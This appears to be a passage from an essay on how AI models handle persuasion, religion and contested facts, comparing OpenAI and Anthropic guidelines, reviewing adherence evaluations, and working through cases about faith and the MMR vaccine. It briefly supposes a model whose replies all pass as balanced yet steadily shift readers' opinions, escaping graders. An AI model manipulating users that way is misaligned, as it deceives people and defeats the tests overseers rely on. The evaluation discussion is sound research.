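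Users can also ask for an argument, much as someone might invite a missionary in and remain free to ask him to leave. If a user says that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change his mind, OpenAI's 2025 version counts a refusal as a mistake. Anthropic doesn't consider a persuasive essay dishonest when a user has requested it, because nobody takes it for Claude's opinion.

OpenAI was more careful about politics. In one example from the 2025 version, a 41-year-old father of two daughters wants to test his support for a candidate. The assistant may give him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the rival, but nothing tailored to persuade him. Otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. That worry is reasonable, but personal details added so little in the British experiments that the general arguments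 OpenAI allows may persuade people about as well as tailored ones.

The largest exception is for operators. Under the 2025 rules, a company that builds on OpenAI's model could instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know about the instruction. For its own product, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a promise never to use hidden system instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. The same model can therefore be objective in ChatGPT and argue for one side in another company's app. A church that runs its own chatbot needs that freedom, but if an app looks neutral, the codes' rules on openness would require the operator to tell users about the instruction.

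### Do models follow these rules?

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering every part of the Model Spec that concerns text. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent, the highest score. Two later models scored 84 and 87 percent.

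These figures cover topics ranging from haiku to bomb-making, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate result for steering or persuasion. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are simple and the scores are not weighted by importance. The test predates the October rewrite, when OpenAI again admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

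In November 2025 Anthropic published a narrower test. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and had Claude judge whether the two replies were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of pairs, and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. This test comes closer to measuring what a chaplain's patients would care about, although Claude was judging its own replies as well as other models'. Unlike Israelsen and colleagues' test, it did not cover religion.

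*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that there are significant gaps in the evidence on whether models follow their developers' published rules. One gap is that tests of adherence grade what the model writes but don't measure how it affects the reader, so they could miss a model whose replies all pass as balanced but still shift people's opinions in one direction. A developer could check for this by asking people their opinions before and after an ordinary conversation about, say, immigration.

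### Can a machine bear witness?

Evangelicals have also asked whether an AI system can do a missionary's job even when everyone wants it to. Huizinga (2025) considers this question in *The Use of AI in Proclamation Evangelism*, written for the Lausanne Movement, a worldwide evangelical network. She accepts that AI could help by translating scripture quickly, drafting material that suits a local culture, warning missionaries of threats in hostile countries and taking over paperwork, which would leave them more time for prayer and people.

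She thinks AI must "serve, not supplant" the human evangelist. Evangelism involves testimony to "lived experience" with Jesus, which a machine doesn't have, and a person who turns up at the door has shown that they cared enough to come.

People who want to use AI more freely argue that a printed Bible has no lived experience either, and evangelicals have given away millions of them. They also argue that someone in a country where meeting a missionary could lead to prison may have only a chatbot to ask. These are good reasons to let a chatbot explain Christianity, but they don't make it a witness. A Bible contains the testimony of people who wrote it down, while a chatbot composes new sentences and can write "Jesus changed my life" without having had any such experience. It would be more honest for the chatbot to pass on a real convert's story and say whose it is.

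Huizinga also mentions that algorithms could put the gospel into people's social media feeds "in season and out of season", a phrase from Paul's instructions to Timothy. Unlike Timothy, an algorithm could follow this instruction without ever needing to rest, and doing so would conflict with the rules on persistence.

### "Is my religion true?"

Suppose Hannah, who grew up in a strict Protestant church, types this question. A chaplain would probably ask what prompted it. The assistant can ask that too, and explain why people in her church find their faith convincing and why others don't. It should not give a verdict. If she asks for its opinion, it can say that it won't take a side and that its account may have a bias it hasn't detected.

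Hannah's religion may also include claims that people can check. If her church teaches that the earth is six thousand years old, the assistant should tell her that the earth is about four and a half billion years old, and that many Christians accept this. That answer may unsettle her faith more than an hour of argument from an atheist would. A hospital chaplain could leave geology to others, but an assistant that people use to look things up would be hiding relevant facts if it did the same.

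She might then ask the assistant to argue her out of her religion as hard as it can. Most chaplains would decline, but the assistant can agree if she is an adult and not in distress. It should use honest arguments and afterwards offer the best replies to them. It should not resume the argument when she comes back the next week for help with a job application.

### "Is this vaccine safe?"

Tom asks about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for his one-year-old daughter. A chaplain would tell him to ask a doctor. An assistant that stayed in the chaplain's role and told him that views differ would mislead him, because the evidence is very good. It should answer more like a nurse and tell him that the vaccine is safe for nearly all children, though some get a fever or a rash and a few have a seizure brought on by fever. Doctors don't give it to children with severely weakened immune systems.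 Large studies have found no link with autism.

An AI assistant can't simply repeat whatever a government says. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to cast doubt on the statement that vaccines don't cause autism, although the studies supporting that statement had not changed. "Settled" has to mean that the evidence is strong, and a developer should be able to show users that evidence.

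If Tom isn't convinced, the assistant should respond to his reasons one at a time. It may recommend the vaccine, as a nurse would, but it should not leave out the risk of seizures or exaggerate the danger of measles to get the right result. When he says he has heard enough, it should stop. But his daughter is the one who could catch measles, and she can't weigh the evidence herself, so the assistant could fairly suggest once more that he talk to her doctor.

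Tom might also be a Catholic who has heard that the vaccine has something to do with abortion. The assistant should tell him the facts plainly. Manufacturers grow the rubella virus in cells descended from a foetus aborted in the 1960s, and in 2005 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life concluded that parents may use such vaccines when there is no alternative. If he then asks whether the Academy was right, he is asking the same kind of question as Hannah, and the assistant should again answer like a chaplain.
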